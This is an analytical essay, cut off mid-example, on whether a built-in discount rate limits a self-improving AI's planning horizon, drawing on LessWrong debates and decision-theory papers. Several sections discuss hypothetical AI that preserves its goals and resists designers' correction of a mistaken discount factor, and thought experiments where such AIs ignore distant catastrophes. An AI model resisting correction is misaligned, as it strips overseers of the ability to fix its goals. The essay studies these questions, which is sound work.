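# Would a fixed discount rate stop a self-improving AI from extending its planning horizon?

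## Discount rates, planning horizons and self-improvement

Temporal discounting means giving an outcome less weight the later it comes. Economists discount when they compare a benefit today with one in thirty years, and psychologists study discounting by asking people to choose between a small reward now and a larger one later. Computer scientists build it into many artificial agents that learn from rewards. How steeply an agent discounts largely determines how far ahead it plans. An agent that halves the weight of an outcome for every day of delay has almost no reason to prepare for next year, while one that reduces the weight by a tenth of a percent per year has reason to prepare for the next several centuries.

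A self-improving AI can change its own software or hardware to pursue its goals better. Suppose its designers give it a discount rate, which makes it prefer sooner results to later ones, and it then becomes far more capable. It could now plan much further ahead. Around 2010, people on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, argued over whether such a system would do so. Tim Tyler contended that a built-in discount rate would survive self-improvement and keep the system needlessly short-sighted.

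### Two reasons to favour the present

A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Here, "prefers" means that the agent picks the actions it expects to lead to those outcomes, and it need not imply feelings. Terminal preferences are for things the agent values for their own sake, and instrumental preferences are for things it values as a means. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) makes the same distinction between "final" and "instrumental" goals. A chess program whose only terminal preference is to win games may still have an instrumental preference for more memory.

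An agent can favour the present because later rewards are less certain or simply because they come later. In *Rationality and Time Bias*, Podgorski (2025) compares dinner at a favourite restaurant tonight with a voucher for the same dinner in a year. The voucher counts for less because the restaurant may have closed by then, or the diner's tastes may have changed. He distinguishes this from pure time bias, which responds to the date itself and would remain even if the later dinner were certain.

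For an artificial agent, the voucher is an example of instrumental discounting, in which the agent gives later outcomes less weight because of risk, poor forecasts, weak influence or the returns it forgoes by waiting. In terminal discounting, which corresponds to pure time bias, the agent values an outcome less only because it comes later. Fixed discounting is terminal discounting with a discount function that designers write into the agent's terminal preferences and do not intend the agent to revise.

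Callender's *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting* traces this separation to the economist W. S. Jevons, who in 1871 multiplied the utility of a future good by its probability and then by a separate factor for its distance in time. Jevons thought that the probability belonged in the calculation, but that a person of "perfect good sense and foresight" would leave out the factor for time.

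### From a rate to a horizon

A discount function gives the weight of an outcome at each length of delay. Under exponential discounting the rate is constant, so each further year removes the same share of the weight that is left. The discount factor γ (gamma) is the weight kept after one year. The discount rate ρ (rho) is the proportional loss of weight per unit of time, and if the loss runs continuously the two are linked by γ = e^(−ρ). An agent that expects utility u₀ this year, u₁ next year and so on then values the whole stream at

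U = u₀ + γu₁ + γ²u₂ + … = Σ γ^t u_t

Callender illustrates discounting with Homer, who values a doughnut tomorrow at half a doughnut today. His discount factor γ is therefore 0.5 per day, and a doughnut the day after tomorrow is worth a quarter of one today. If he has two doughnuts, he gets 2 units of utility from eating both today, 1.5 from eating one today and one tomorrow, and 1 from saving both for tomorrow.

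The formula implies a horizon. If every year brings the same utility u, for ever, the whole stream is worth u/(1 − γ), and the part after the first T years is worth γ^T × u/(1 − γ). The share of value beyond year T is therefore γ^T. At γ = 0.95 and T = 90, that share is 0.0099, so about 99% of the stream's discounted value lies within the first 90 years.

| Discount factor γ | Weight lost per year | Half the value lies within | 99% of the value lies within |
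|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10% | 7 years | 44 years |
| 0.95 | 5% | 14 years | 90 years |
| 0.99 | 1% | 69 years | 458 years |
| 0.999 | 0.1% | 693 years | 4,603 years |

The agent counts these years from the moment of choice. After ten years, an agent with γ = 0.95 will still look about 90 years ahead, to a date ten years later than before. A horizon counts as longer here only if the agent looks more years ahead.

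An agent with no terminal discounting can weight future outcomes in the same way. If it faces a 5% chance of destruction each year (its hazard rate) and can gain nothing once destroyed, it will give an outcome t years away a weight of 0.95^t. An observer who saw only its choices could not tell it from an agent with a terminal γ of 0.95. But if the first agent moves to a safer building and its hazard rate falls to 1%, its 99% horizon grows from 90 years to 458. The same reduction in risk would leave the second agent's terminal γ at 0.95, because that γ is part of its utility function.

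### What the agent forecasts and what it acts on

"Horizon" can mean two things, and a fixed discount rate affects them differently. An agent's prediction horizon is how far ahead it finds forecasting worthwhile. Its decision horizon is how far ahead outcomes can still change its choice by more than a stated amount.

A woman is deciding whether to do the laundry this morning. Her clean shirts run out on Thursday, so she must wash by then whatever the weather. When she had to telephone for a forecast, she asked about today and tomorrow. Now her phone shows two weeks, and she scrolls to the end because looking takes almost no effort and the second week might be slightly useful. Her prediction horizon has grown from two days to fourteen, but her decision horizon is still Thursday, because the longer forecast doesn't change when her shirts run out.

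A fixed discount factor γ limits how far ahead an agent has reason to plan. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) gives a bound. In its model, each time step contributes between 0 and 1 to total utility before discounting, so two possible histories that match for the first T steps can differ in total utility by at most γ^T/(1 − γ). With yearly steps and γ = 0.95, total utility can't exceed 20, and after 90 matching years the remaining difference is under 0.2. If differences under 0.2 are too small to count, the decision horizon is at most 90 years, whatever hardware the agent runs on.

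The prediction horizon is not fixed in this way. By the same bound, everything from year 120 onward is worth at most about 0.04 to this agent. If forecasting that period takes computing time worth a whole unit of utility, the agent does better to skip the forecast. Once the computing time needed is worth only a thousandth of a unit, the forecast may well be worth making. More efficient computing can therefore extend the prediction horizon even if γ stays the same.

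A fixed discount rate therefore leaves a self-improving AI free to look further ahead, but it limits how much the AI will do about what it foresees. This limit depends on the cap that Everitt and colleagues place on each step's utility. Without a cap, a large enough payoff can outweigh any delay. At γ = 0.95 per year, for example, an outcome 200 years away must be roughly 28,500 times as good as one available today to match it.

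### Why the rate is usually constant

The arithmetic so far assumes a constant discount rate. *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality* recounts how Paul Samuelson chose a constant rate in 1937 for simplicity and denied that his model had any bearing on what policy should be. Frank Ramsey, who had worked with similar mathematics in 1928, called discounting utility in any form "ethically indefensible".

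Exponential discounting became a standard of rationality after Robert Strotz proved in 1955 that a constant discount rate makes an agent time-consistent. Such an agent will still judge a plan best later if it judges it best now and learns nothing new. Other economists then derived exponential discounting from axioms, as earlier theorists had derived expected utility maximisation. The key axiom is stationarity, which requires an agent to rank two outcomes by how good each is and how much time separates them, regardless of how far in the future they are.

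Callender disputes that rationality demands any of this. A diner might prefer the sequence fish, vegetables, fish to the sequence vegetables, fish, vegetables. If an extra fish dinner is added to the start of both, stationarity requires her to still prefer the first sequence, which now begins with fish two nights in a row. She may dislike that repetition even if the second fish would taste as good as the first, and it is hard to see what mistake she has made. Callender then builds the strongest argument he can for the exponential norm, based on the arbitrariness of caring about mere position in time and the danger that others will exploit an agent whose plans shift. He rejects that argument and holds that discounting at a changing rate is often rational.

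*A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality* makes a related argument, deriving stationarity from temporal neutrality, the thesis that position in time has no significance by itself. A reader who accepts that thesis may wonder why an agent should discount at all, and a discount rate of zero is also constant.

Callender notes that exponential discounting places no upper limit on the discount rate. An exponential discounter may care about almost nothing beyond the present moment and follow a perfectly consistent plan to its own ruin. Consistency alone will not make an artificial agent that discounts this way patient, so any pressure towards patience would have to come from somewhere else.

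### Why an agent would keep its discount rate

A self-improving agent that can edit its own code could presumably edit γ, and then the 90 years would no longer apply. The standard reason to expect γ to survive comes from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) described "drives", or tendencies that sufficiently advanced AI systems will show unless something explicitly counteracts them. One is self-improvement, and another is protecting the system's own utility function, which later writers call goal preservation. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, Omohundro (2009) explained that the best way for a system to do well by its utility function is "to maximize your utility, not some other utility".

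For example, suppose an agent with γ = 0.95 could rewrite itself to have γ = 0.99. It has the means for only one of two projects. The quick one yields 10 units of utility this year, and the slow one yields 100 units in 60 years.

1. The agent predicts what its rewritten self would do. At γ = 0.99 the slow project is worth about 55 units, so the rewritten agent would choose it.
2. The agent scores that future with the utility function it has now, since that is the function by which it makes every choice. At γ = 0.95 the slow project is worth 4.6 units.
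3. It compares this with the future in which it stays as it is and takes the quick project, worth 10 units.
4. The rewrite would cost it 5.4 units, so it declines.

If an agent that discounts the future rewrote itself to be more patient, the rewritten agent would rate the change as a large gain. But the original agent makes the choice using its current discount rate, so it sees no benefit in patience for its own sake.

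A rewrite that makes the agent's forecasts faster or less computationally demanding easily passes the same test, because it yields more by the agent's present standard. A system could therefore become vastly more capable while keeping its original discount rate. Omohundro notes that a better algorithm improves performance forever, whereas a subtle change of goals could, from the system's current perspective, ruin its entire future. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013) gives the example of a chess robot that resists being changed to play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

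Everitt and colleagues formalized the argument and found that it holds only if the agent judges futures by its present utility function and foresees how a rewrite would change its later actions. A "hedonistic" agent fails the first condition. It scores each future with whatever utility function it will have by then, so it does best by installing one that gives everything the maximum score. An "ignorant" agent uses its present utility function but fails the second condition, so it is indifferent between rewrites and may damage itself by accident. A "realistic" agent meets both conditions, and Everitt and colleagues proved that every policy (rule for choosing actions) it moves to remains optimal by its original utility function.

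Their model of utility rewrites does not let the agent edit γ. The theorem still covers changes to the discount rate indirectly, because it covers changes of policy, and the agent could adopt a policy suited to γ = 0.99. A larger gap is the assumption that the agent knows what each rewrite will do to it. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that AI systems may avoid self-improvement altogether because they could not be sure that a more capable version would share their goals.

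Goal preservation also has exceptions. Omohundro lists three, the most practical of which arises in conflicts, where a system may gain by adding a desire to retaliate, even at a loss to itself, to its utility function and letting its rivals see the change. Self-Aware Systems adds that a very poor system might accept payment for altering its goals. Similarly, a short-sighted agent would have reason to become patient if a trading partner immediately paid it more than it would lose by the change, as judged by its current discount rate.

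Despite these cases, *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) still lists final goal preservation among the commonly suggested convergent goals, meaning goals that help with a very wide range of others. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent will resist correction if its makers specified its utility function wrongly. If designers chose a discount factor of 0.95 and later wished they had chosen 0.99, the agent would have a reason to keep 0.95.

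## The 2008–2011 dispute over building a discount rate into a superintelligence

In *Against discount rates*, a January 2008 post on the blog Overcoming Bias, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to treating benefits as more important simply because they come sooner. He accepted that inflation, forgone investment returns and the risk of catastrophe can all be reasons to give later benefits less weight. But he rejected the idea that a poor family's clean water in 2008 is in itself 5% more important than a similar family's in 2009, and compared that idea to racial discrimination.

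A 5% annual discount is small over one year but compounds over longer periods. At γ = 0.95, an outcome a century away has a weight of 0.95^100, or about 0.0059. Anyone who discounts at that rate must therefore prefer saving one person from torture today to saving 168 people from torture a century later. After about 4,490 years, the ratio reaches a googol (10^100) to one.

Yudkowsky also reported that some AI designers could not make their mathematics work over an infinite future, so they proposed an AI whose planning stops after a thousand years. Such an AI would readily do something that made the galaxy explode if the explosion came after year 1,000.

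A cut-off differs from a discount rate. It gives year 1,000 full weight and year 1,001 none, whereas an agent with γ = 0.95 gives both years a weight of about 5 × 10^−23. The exponential agent is more short-sighted, since an explosion only a few centuries away would count for almost nothing. But if the cut-off is a fixed date, the horizon shrinks as that date approaches, so in year 990 the agent has ten years left to plan for, however powerful it has become.

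The post grew out of a conversation with Carl Shulman, another researcher on AI risk, who had noticed that an exponential discount gives past outcomes more weight than present ones. At a 5% annual rate, an outcome's weight is multiplied by 0.95 for each year into the future and divided by 0.95 for each year into the past. An outcome in 1600 therefore has about 1.2 billion times the weight of the same outcome in 2008. An AI with this utility function would give up a guaranteed benefit now for a one-in-a-billion chance of conferring the same benefit in 1600, so it would have an enormous incentive to spend everything it had on attempting time travel. Yudkowsky told his readers that anyone who would not burn 1,226,786,652 people today to save Giordano Bruno, the philosopher burned at the stake in 1600, does not have a 5% discount rate in their terminal preferences.

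### Replies to the 2008 post

One commenter thought that a thousand-year limit would do less harm than Yudkowsky claimed. If the AI wants to put the world into a state that people want, it will prevent the galaxy from exploding in year 1,001, even though it assigns no value to that year, because people alive in year 1,000 will not want to live in a galaxy that is about to explode. This protects the future only as far as those people look ahead, and it depends on what exactly the AI values. If it values their feeling satisfied, it could let the explosion happen and keep them from finding out beforehand, because any dismay would come after its thousand years.

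One reply to Shulman's argument was that an AI in a hurry would not waste time on a hopeless project. But with weights in the billions, the AI could ignore a project only if its chance of success were extremely small. Other commenters pointed out that an agent with no terminal discounting might behave just as strangely. It might also pursue time travel, if resources sent into the past could grow exponentially on the way to the present. It would also have an unlimited incentive to escape the eventual cooling of the universe, however slim its chances.

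A designer could also block Shulman's case directly by giving every past date a weight of 1. Ordinary decisions can't change the past, so the weight given to it doesn't affect them. The agent would choose exactly as before in every case that doesn't involve time travel.

Some objections came from economics. A 5% interest rate means that people will trade $1.05 next year for $1 today, and one commenter asked how it could be absurd to judge a family's water by a standard that people apply to themselves. But an interest rate reflects both impatience and the reasons for discounting that Yudkowsky had set aside. Another commenter cited the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who thought that interest arises from economic development because entrepreneurs must pay to draw resources away from their usual uses. If Schumpeter was right, people with no terminal preference for the present would still charge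 each other interest.

Robin Hanson, the economist who ran Overcoming Bias, thought that people clearly care less about other times than their own. Many people now dead wanted their descendants to remember and revere them. The living could grant that wish without changing the past, but mostly they don't. Hanson proposed treating generations as parties with conflicting interests who might make deals, so that people today would invest for the future and people in the future would honour them in return. His observation is awkward for exponential discounting as well as for Yudkowsky, because a constant rate extended into the past makes the dead count for more than the living.

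Yudkowsky's examples rely on readers finding the consequences of a 5% rate unacceptable. *Rationalists don't care about the future*, another LessWrong post, challenges that method. It argues that people who dislike the result of a calculation may still discount exponentially, and that when a gut feeling conflicts with the calculation, the feeling is usually wrong. This is a fair warning to people trying to work out their own discount rate. But a designer is choosing a rate for an AI that doesn't have one yet, so disliking the consequences of 5% is a good reason to choose another number.

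### Tyler's argument

Tim Tyler took up the question in LessWrong threads around 2010 and 2011. He did not accept the time-travel argument, but he agreed that discounting had no place in a machine's terminal preferences. His reason was what would happen when the machine improved itself:

1. Most of the discounting that agents do has four causes. They may die before a benefit arrives, they age and so get less out of later benefits, they predict the distant future poorly, and they have little influence over it.
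2. These causes depend largely on the agent's own abilities, so they shrink as the agent improves.
3. A self-improving agent preserves its terminal preferences.
4. A discount rate built into those preferences will therefore stay the same after the reasons for it have weakened.
5. The agent will then favour the present more than its circumstances warrant, which makes it a "handicapped superintelligence".

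Tyler concluded that designers should describe the state of the world they want and let the machine work out how much to favour the present.

He illustrated the causes with examples from his own life. He would rather receive his grandmother's inheritance soon than years later, because he would be younger and fitter. He also thought more about tomorrow than about a day next year, because he could predict tomorrow better and do more about it. Next year would matter too, but he could prepare for it closer to the time. A machine would have no such reason to want its inheritance early if it did not age, and it would have less reason to put off preparing if it could forecast a year ahead.

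Tyler acknowledged that premise 2 has limits. Even a superintelligence may struggle to predict the weather far ahead unless it can control it, and a large object from space could still destroy the machine. Under his proposal, the agent would extend its planning horizon as it improved, but the risks and uncertainties it could not remove would limit how far.

Premise 1 makes a constant rate look like a poor substitute even before the agent improves itself. A constant yearly chance of death is mathematically equivalent to exponential discounting, as Tyler's main opponent pointed out, but there is no reason to expect other kinds of uncertainty to follow the same curve. Astronomers can predict an eclipse centuries ahead, but nobody can tell until shortly beforehand whether clouds will hide it. A designer who uses one rate for all four causes will make the agent too doubtful about the eclipse and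 too confident about the clouds.

Premise 3 is Omohundro's goal preservation, which holds under the two conditions that Everitt and colleagues identified.

A built-in discount rate limits an AI's decision horizon, but its prediction horizon can still grow. Tyler therefore overstated the effect when he wrote that a "super-Deep Blue", an imagined successor to IBM's chess computer, could never extend its prediction horizon if it had a built-in discount rate. He also imagined an ethics graduate complaining that a computer at the Met Office, Britain's weather service, was too future-oriented because it looked three months ahead. That complaint would be foolish, and a discount rate would not support it, because at 5% a year a three-month delay removes only about 1.3% of an outcome's weight.

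Whether an agent's neglect of the distant future is a handicap depends on whose preferences we judge it by. The agent loses nothing by its own preferences. The neglect is a serious defect for designers who care about the distant future, but if the designers themselves have a terminal preference for the present, an agent that shares it is doing what they want.

### Whether people discount for its own sake

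Tyler's main opponent, apparently a user called Perplexed, thought that people do have such a preference. Perplexed accepted that risk and poor forecasts are reasons to discount, and did not want to write them into a utility function, but argued that people would still discount somewhat without them. Evolution may have made people impatient because impatience helped them survive, but that doesn't make impatience merely a means to an end for the person who feels it. Similarly, people today enjoy cake for its own sake, even though a taste for sugar once helped people find calories.

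Tyler accepted that an agent could have terminal discounting, since an agent can have any utility function, and he said natural selection had probably produced some animals that do. But he found no trace of it in himself and expected it to die out like cannibalism and slavery. He thought building it into machines would only pass on a human weakness. Perplexed replied that they had different values and that Tyler wanted to replace imperfect human values with something tidier.

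Perplexed asked whether 10 extra units of utility now are better than 11 in 20 years. At 5% a year, the 11 units are worth about 3.9 today, and they beat the 10 only if the rate is below about 0.5%. One commenter thought the question was confused, because a unit of utility should already include any preference about timing. Perplexed accepted that convention and returned to the example of clean water. Judging in 2011, Perplexed would get a few percent more utility from a family having clean water in 2012 than from an equivalent family having it in 2013, and saw no moral error in that.

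Examples that isolated this preference were hard to find. Perplexed had argued that someone in 2007 should care more about the 2008 water supply than the 2009 one, if only because she would have another year to work on 2009. Tyler answered that this was instrumental discounting. A third commenter then simplified the case so that the choice came only once, both families would survive either way, and a year of clean water had no further effects. That commenter would then be indifferent between the two years, and anyone who still preferred the earlier one would be discounting for its own sake.

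Tyler also proposed a behavioural test. If someone takes up a safer life and then discounts less, the discounting was a response to risk. The reply was that a rational agent with some terminal discounting would also respond to lower risk, so the test shows only that the person is rational. Suppose an agent has a terminal γ of 0.97 and a 5% yearly chance of dying. Its choices will reflect a combined factor of 0.95 × 0.97, or about 0.92. If the risk falls to 1%, the combined factor will rise to about 0.96. The rise shows that the agent responds to risk, but risk alone would give a factor of 0.99, and the remaining gap is due to terminal discounting. Tyler's fuller version of the test allows for this by calculating the discounting that ageing, mortality and uncertainty would produce and treating any departure from it as terminal. This would be difficult to do with people, whose risks and forecasting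 errors are hard to measure.

Neither side had much of an argument for a particular discount rate. Perplexed complained that Tyler and Yudkowsky had merely asserted that the rate should be zero, and admitted to having given no reason for any other rate. Perplexed's position was closer to that of most economists. Rizzo and Whitman, in *Escaping Paternalism Book Club*, describe the view that all discounting is irrational as defensible but highly uncommon among economists, who usually look for irrationality in inconsistent rates. But Tyler's case concerned machines, and a preference that is rational for a person can be unwise to give to a machine.

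He also had a practical reason to keep discounting low. The political scientist Robert Axelrod had suggested that people betray each other more when the future matters less to them, because the prospect of later cooperation no longer restrains them. Tyler added that governments already do a lot of harm by looking no further than the next election, and he hoped machines would help correct this.

Perplexed also did not want designers to set a permanent discount rate, and preferred an AI that learned its rate from humanity. The wider debate did, however, include a proposal to hard-wire a steep rate.

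### Weak and strong time invariance

Perplexed thought that Yudkowsky reached a rate of zero by assuming too strong a principle. Write V(t, s) for the value that someone judging in year t places on a human life in year s. The two principles that Perplexed distinguished are then:

- **Strong time invariance:** V(t, t + 1) = V(t, t + 101)
- **Weak time invariance:** V(t, t + 1) = V(t + 100, t + 101)

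Under strong time invariance, a person today values a life next year and a life in 101 years equally. Under weak time invariance, a person today values a life one year ahead as much as a person a century from now will value a life one year ahead of them.

A rate of zero satisfies both principles. A rate of 5% violates strong invariance because it gives a life next year a weight of 0.95 and a life in 101 years a weight of about 0.0056. It satisfies weak invariance because each judge gives a weight of 0.95 to a life one year away. Strong invariance, applied to every pair of dates, is the claim that the rate should be zero. Perplexed rejected it and accepted weak invariance.

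Perplexed added that a principle both sides could accept, the time invariance of moral preference, shows only that discounting must be exponential. But that conclusion requires two conditions. The first, weak time invariance, is that an outcome's weight depends only on its delay. Hyperbolic discounting, in which the rate falls as the delay grows, meets this condition. The second, time consistency, is that the relative weight of two dates stays the same as they draw nearer. Another LessWrong commenter pointed out that an agent can be consistent without discounting exponentially if it gives each calendar date a weight and never changes it. The AI that stops planning at a fixed date is an example.

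| Way of weighting the future | Weak time invariance | Time consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic, by delay | Yes | No |
| Fixed weights for calendar dates, such as a stop date | No | Yes |
| Exponential, including a rate of zero | Yes | Yes |

Together, the two conditions give the exponential form. By weak invariance, the weight of an outcome k years away is a function D(k), with D(0) = 1. By consistency, the ratio between the weights of two consecutive years must be the same when the earlier year is k years away as when it has arrived. So D(k + 1)/D(k) = D(1)/D(0) = D(1) for every k. Writing γ for D(1) gives D(2) = γ², D(3) = γ³ and in general D(k) = γ^k. The derivation does not fix γ, which could be 0.5, 0.95 or 1, so Perplexed was right that consistency does not imply a discount rate of zero.

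Perplexed's claim that most of mankind, if asked, would reject a zero rate was a weaker argument. *A New Argument for EDU*, a defence of exponentially discounted utility, notes that the preferences people report in psychologists' surveys tend not to fit exponential discounting. It does not count this against exponential discounting as a norm, because people often fall short of norms. A defender of the zero rate can say the same about people who reject it. Anyone who thinks survey answers can refute a zero rate would have to abandon exponential discounting too.

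### Endless futures

Perplexed also had a mathematical reason for discounting. Suppose an agent expects to live forever and must choose between 1 unit of utility every year and 2 units every year. Without discounting, both streams add up to infinity, so the agent can't use the totals to choose the better one. With a discount factor of γ = 0.95, the streams are worth 20 and 40. Perplexed used the example of a go player deciding how many lessons to take, and concluded that even an ideal agent must discount if its future has no end.

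Yudkowsky had faced a version of this objection in 2008. A commenter named Peter, unsure whether the remark about thousand-year AIs referred to him, said he wanted a bounded utility function, which can never exceed some maximum and need not involve discounting. Yudkowsky replied that he had also been thinking of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. He argued that nobody whose own utility function is unbounded should build an AI with a bounded one, and that researchers should instead find mathematics that can handle unbounded utility. Another commenter asked why he assumed that human utility functions are unbounded. Perplexed thought the call for better mathematics was worth taking seriously, but preferred to use discounting until someone developed it.

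Tyler doubted that the problem would arise in practice. He said that people can barely see ten years ahead and that the universe will eventually run down. As a theoretical answer, he proposed maximising utility over the next T years and letting T grow without limit.

This works for the two streams. Over T years they yield T and 2T units, so the agent prefers the second whatever T is. It fails in other cases. In an invented example that neither side used, an agent may stop once, in any year, and receives t/(t + 1) units if it stops in year t.

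| Year of stopping | Payoff | Value at γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.475 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.602 |
| 3 | 0.750 | 0.643 |
| 4 | 0.800 | 0.652 |
| 5 | 0.833 | 0.645 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.006 |

For any T, the best undiscounted plan is to wait until year T and then stop, which yields a reward of T/(T + 1). As T grows, the wait gets longer. In the limit the agent waits forever and never collects anything, although stopping in any year would have been better. The agent with γ = 0.95 stops in year 4 and collects 0.8.

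An agent that always looks the same distance ahead does no better than one whose T grows. If it looks 50 years ahead, it will plan in year 1 to stop in year 51, in year 2 to stop in year 52, and so on forever. Peter's bounded utility function doesn't help either, because the payoffs here never exceed 1 and there is still no best year to stop.

Instrumental discounting does help, so Tyler was partly right. An agent with no terminal discounting will also stop in year 4 if it faces a 5% chance of destruction every year, and in year 31 if the chance is 0.1%. Any constant risk, however small, eventually makes the agent stop waiting.

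But Tyler's own argument implies that the risk will not stay constant, because a self-improving agent will make itself safer. Suppose its risk of destruction is 5% in the first year and halves every year after that. It then has about a 90% chance of surviving forever. Waiting one more year is always worth the risk, so it never stops, and a stream of 1 unit a year again has an infinite expected total. If the agent overcomes its mortality, as premise 2 predicts, mortality may no longer keep its sums finite. Tyler would then have to argue from physics that if the universe runs down, there is a last year in which the agent can act, and it can stop then.

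Even where Perplexed's objection succeeds, it supports only a very low discount rate. With a discount factor γ of 0.999999 per year, a constant stream has a finite value, but half of that value comes more than 693,000 years in the future. Tyler objected to discounting over years and decades. He thought the question was like asking how many angels can dance on the head of a pin once the timescale reached a billion years.

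## An agent with a constant discount rate and growing computing power

Tyler expected a built-in discount rate to keep a machine short-sighted however much computing power it gained. The machine could use that power to forecast, improve itself, expand or run faster, and the rate affects each of these differently. The models below are illustrations rather than predictions, and most of their numbers are arbitrary. In all of them, the rate stays constant while the agent's abilities grow.

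### How far ahead it pays to forecast

Suppose that foreseeing year T is worth V·e^(−ρT) to an agent, where V is the value of the same knowledge about the present year and ρ is the discount rate. The forecast costs c·e^(κT), where κ (kappa) measures how quickly forecasting gets harder with distance. The agent looks ahead to the year in which the cost catches up with the value:

V·e^(−ρT) = c·e^(κT), so T = ln(V/c)/(ρ + κ)

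Suppose κ is 0.10, so that each further year takes about 10.5% more computing to forecast than the one before, and V starts at 1,000 times c. Then suppose computing becomes a thousand times cheaper.

| Discount rate ρ per year | Prediction horizon at the start | After computing costs fall a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69 years | 138 years |
| 0.05 | 46 years | 92 years |
| 1 | 6.3 years | 12.6 years |

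The fall in cost adds 69 years to the horizon with no discounting, 46 years at ρ = 0.05 and about 6 years at ρ = 1. Discounting slows the extension but doesn't stop it. If computing costs halve every two years, the horizon at ρ = 0.05 lengthens by about 2.3 years each year. Even at ρ = 1, where an outcome loses 63% of its weight with each year of delay, it lengthens by almost four months a year.

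For some kinds of planning, it is realistic to assume that the computing needed grows exponentially with the planning horizon. An agent that plans by simulation must consider several actions at each step and several possible results of each action, so the number of possible futures multiplies with every step. Sparse Sampling, a method that Kearns and colleagues published in 2002, draws a small random sample of results instead of examining them all. Its guarantees still require exponentially more computing as the horizon grows, according to *Graph Sparse Sampling* (2026). In the worst case, this growth is unavoidable for a planner that can only query a simulator without seeing how it works.

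*Graph Sparse Sampling* proposes a planner that shares the same sampled states among many branches, where the older method grows a separate tree under each. A better method of this kind might reduce κ as well as c. If κ fell from 0.10 to 0.05 in the model, the starting horizon would grow from 69 years to 138 with no discounting, and from 46 years to 69 at ρ = 0.05. At ρ = 1 it would grow only from 6.3 years to 6.6, so a very impatient agent would gain little from better long-range planning methods.

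Weather is harder to forecast because small errors in the starting conditions grow quickly. Meteorologists long held that this growth limits detailed forecasts to about two weeks. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenged this limit with GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model. They adjusted the starting conditions of twice-daily forecasts for 2020 to minimize the forecasts' error. This reduced the average error at ten days by 86%, and the forecasts remained useful beyond 30 days.

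Nobody yet knows whether forecasters can find such starting conditions in real time. The adjusted conditions helped a second model, Pangu-Weather, much less, reducing its errors by at most 21%, so part of the adjustment had made up for faults in GraphCast itself. More computing power will extend a forecast only if the forecaster can also learn enough about the present.

Terminal discounting shortens the horizon most where the future is easiest to predict. If the computation needed for a weather forecast doubled with each further day, κ would be about 253 per year, and a discount rate of 0.05 would shorten the horizon by only one part in 5,000. Predicting a later eclipse takes barely more computation than predicting the next one, so κ is close to zero and the discount rate accounts for nearly all of the limit on the horizon.

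Tyler and Perplexed argued over whether a lack of computing power is a form of discounting. Tyler pointed to weak chess programs, which examine only the next few moves. They take a piece when they can and miss sacrifices that would help them later, as if they valued short-term gains more. Perplexed replied that a win counts the same after 5 moves or 50, so chess involves no discounting. In Perplexed's view, an agent doesn't bother to predict the future because it is already indifferent to it, rather than the other way around.

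In the formula, a short horizon can result from discounting or from forecasts that need a lot of computation, and extra computing power extends the horizon much more in the second case. An agent with ρ = 1 and V/c = 1,000 looks about six years ahead, as does an agent with no terminal discounting whose forecasts need so much computation that V/c is only 1.9. If c falls by a factor of 1,000, the first agent looks 13 years ahead and the second looks 75. Tyler's chess programs resemble the second agent, which is why they improve so much on faster machines.

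### How far ahead a forecast can change a choice

The longer forecasts can matter very little under the bound from Everitt and colleagues. At γ = 0.95, everything after year 200 is worth at most 0.0007 of one year's maximum utility, or about six hours at that maximum. A forecast beyond year 200 could affect only a choice between plans that were otherwise almost equally good.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines an effective horizon as a span long enough to contain all but a chosen share ε of the discount function's total weight. For exponential discounting, this span is log_γ(ε) steps, rounded up, at every date. In *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (2006), Hutter sets the share at one half, which gives 13.5 steps at γ = 0.95, and remarks that such an agent will not plan more than about 10 to 20 steps ahead. Neither formula includes computing power.

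The table combines this bound with the forecasting model to show what an agent gains as computing gets cheaper, with ρ = 0.05 and κ = 0.10.

| Value of a forecast relative to its cost (V/c) | Prediction horizon | Most that all later years can be worth, in years of maximum utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 46 years | 2.1 |
| 1 million | 92 years | 0.21 |
| 1 billion | 138 years | 0.021 |
| 1 trillion | 184 years | 0.0021 |

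Each thousandfold improvement adds 46 years of foresight and divides the remaining discounted stakes by ten. The forecasting model also overstates the value of forecasting distant years, because it ignores how rarely those forecasts would change a decision. If a later year has a tenth of the discounted stakes of an earlier one, a forecast of the later year is roughly a tenth as likely to change the agent's choice between two plans, and the agent gains about a tenth as much when it does. The value of a forecast then falls as e^(−2ρT), so at ρ = 0.05 a thousandfold improvement adds 35 years instead of 46.

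Suppose an agent with γ = 0.95 discovers that an asteroid will destroy it in 200 years. Today it would give up at most six hours of maximum utility to prevent that. The agent may still survive, because it measures delay from the moment of choice and so gives the collision more weight as the date approaches. Twenty years before impact, it would give up as much as seven years of maximum utility. If deflecting the asteroid takes less than 20 years, the agent will then have good reason to do it.

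If the work takes a century, the agent must start when survival is worth at most 43 days of maximum utility to it. It may then decide that the project isn't worth doing, even if it has a perfect forecast and knows exactly how to deflect the asteroid. A constant rate therefore does the most damage when preparation has to begin long before the benefit arrives. Hutter points out more generally that every effective horizon is too short for some task. For example, a horizon of five moves is enough for tic-tac-toe but far too short for chess.

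### How much self-improvement pays for itself

An agent that improves itself usually gives up something now to be more capable later. Perplexed's go player faces the same trade-off. He plays in a coffee shop forever, gaining 1 unit of utility for each win and losing 1 for each loss. If he plays slowly, a game takes an hour and he wins 70% of the time. If he plays quickly, a game takes 20 minutes and he wins 60% of the time. Slow play brings him 0.4 units an hour on average and quick play brings him 0.6, so he plays quickly.

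He can also take lessons. Each lesson costs 50 units, keeps him away from the coffee shop for a week, and turns 1% of his remaining losses into wins. Perplexed did not specify how much he plays, so assume 40 hours a week.

1. He plays 120 games a week, wins 72 and loses 48, which leaves him 24 units ahead.
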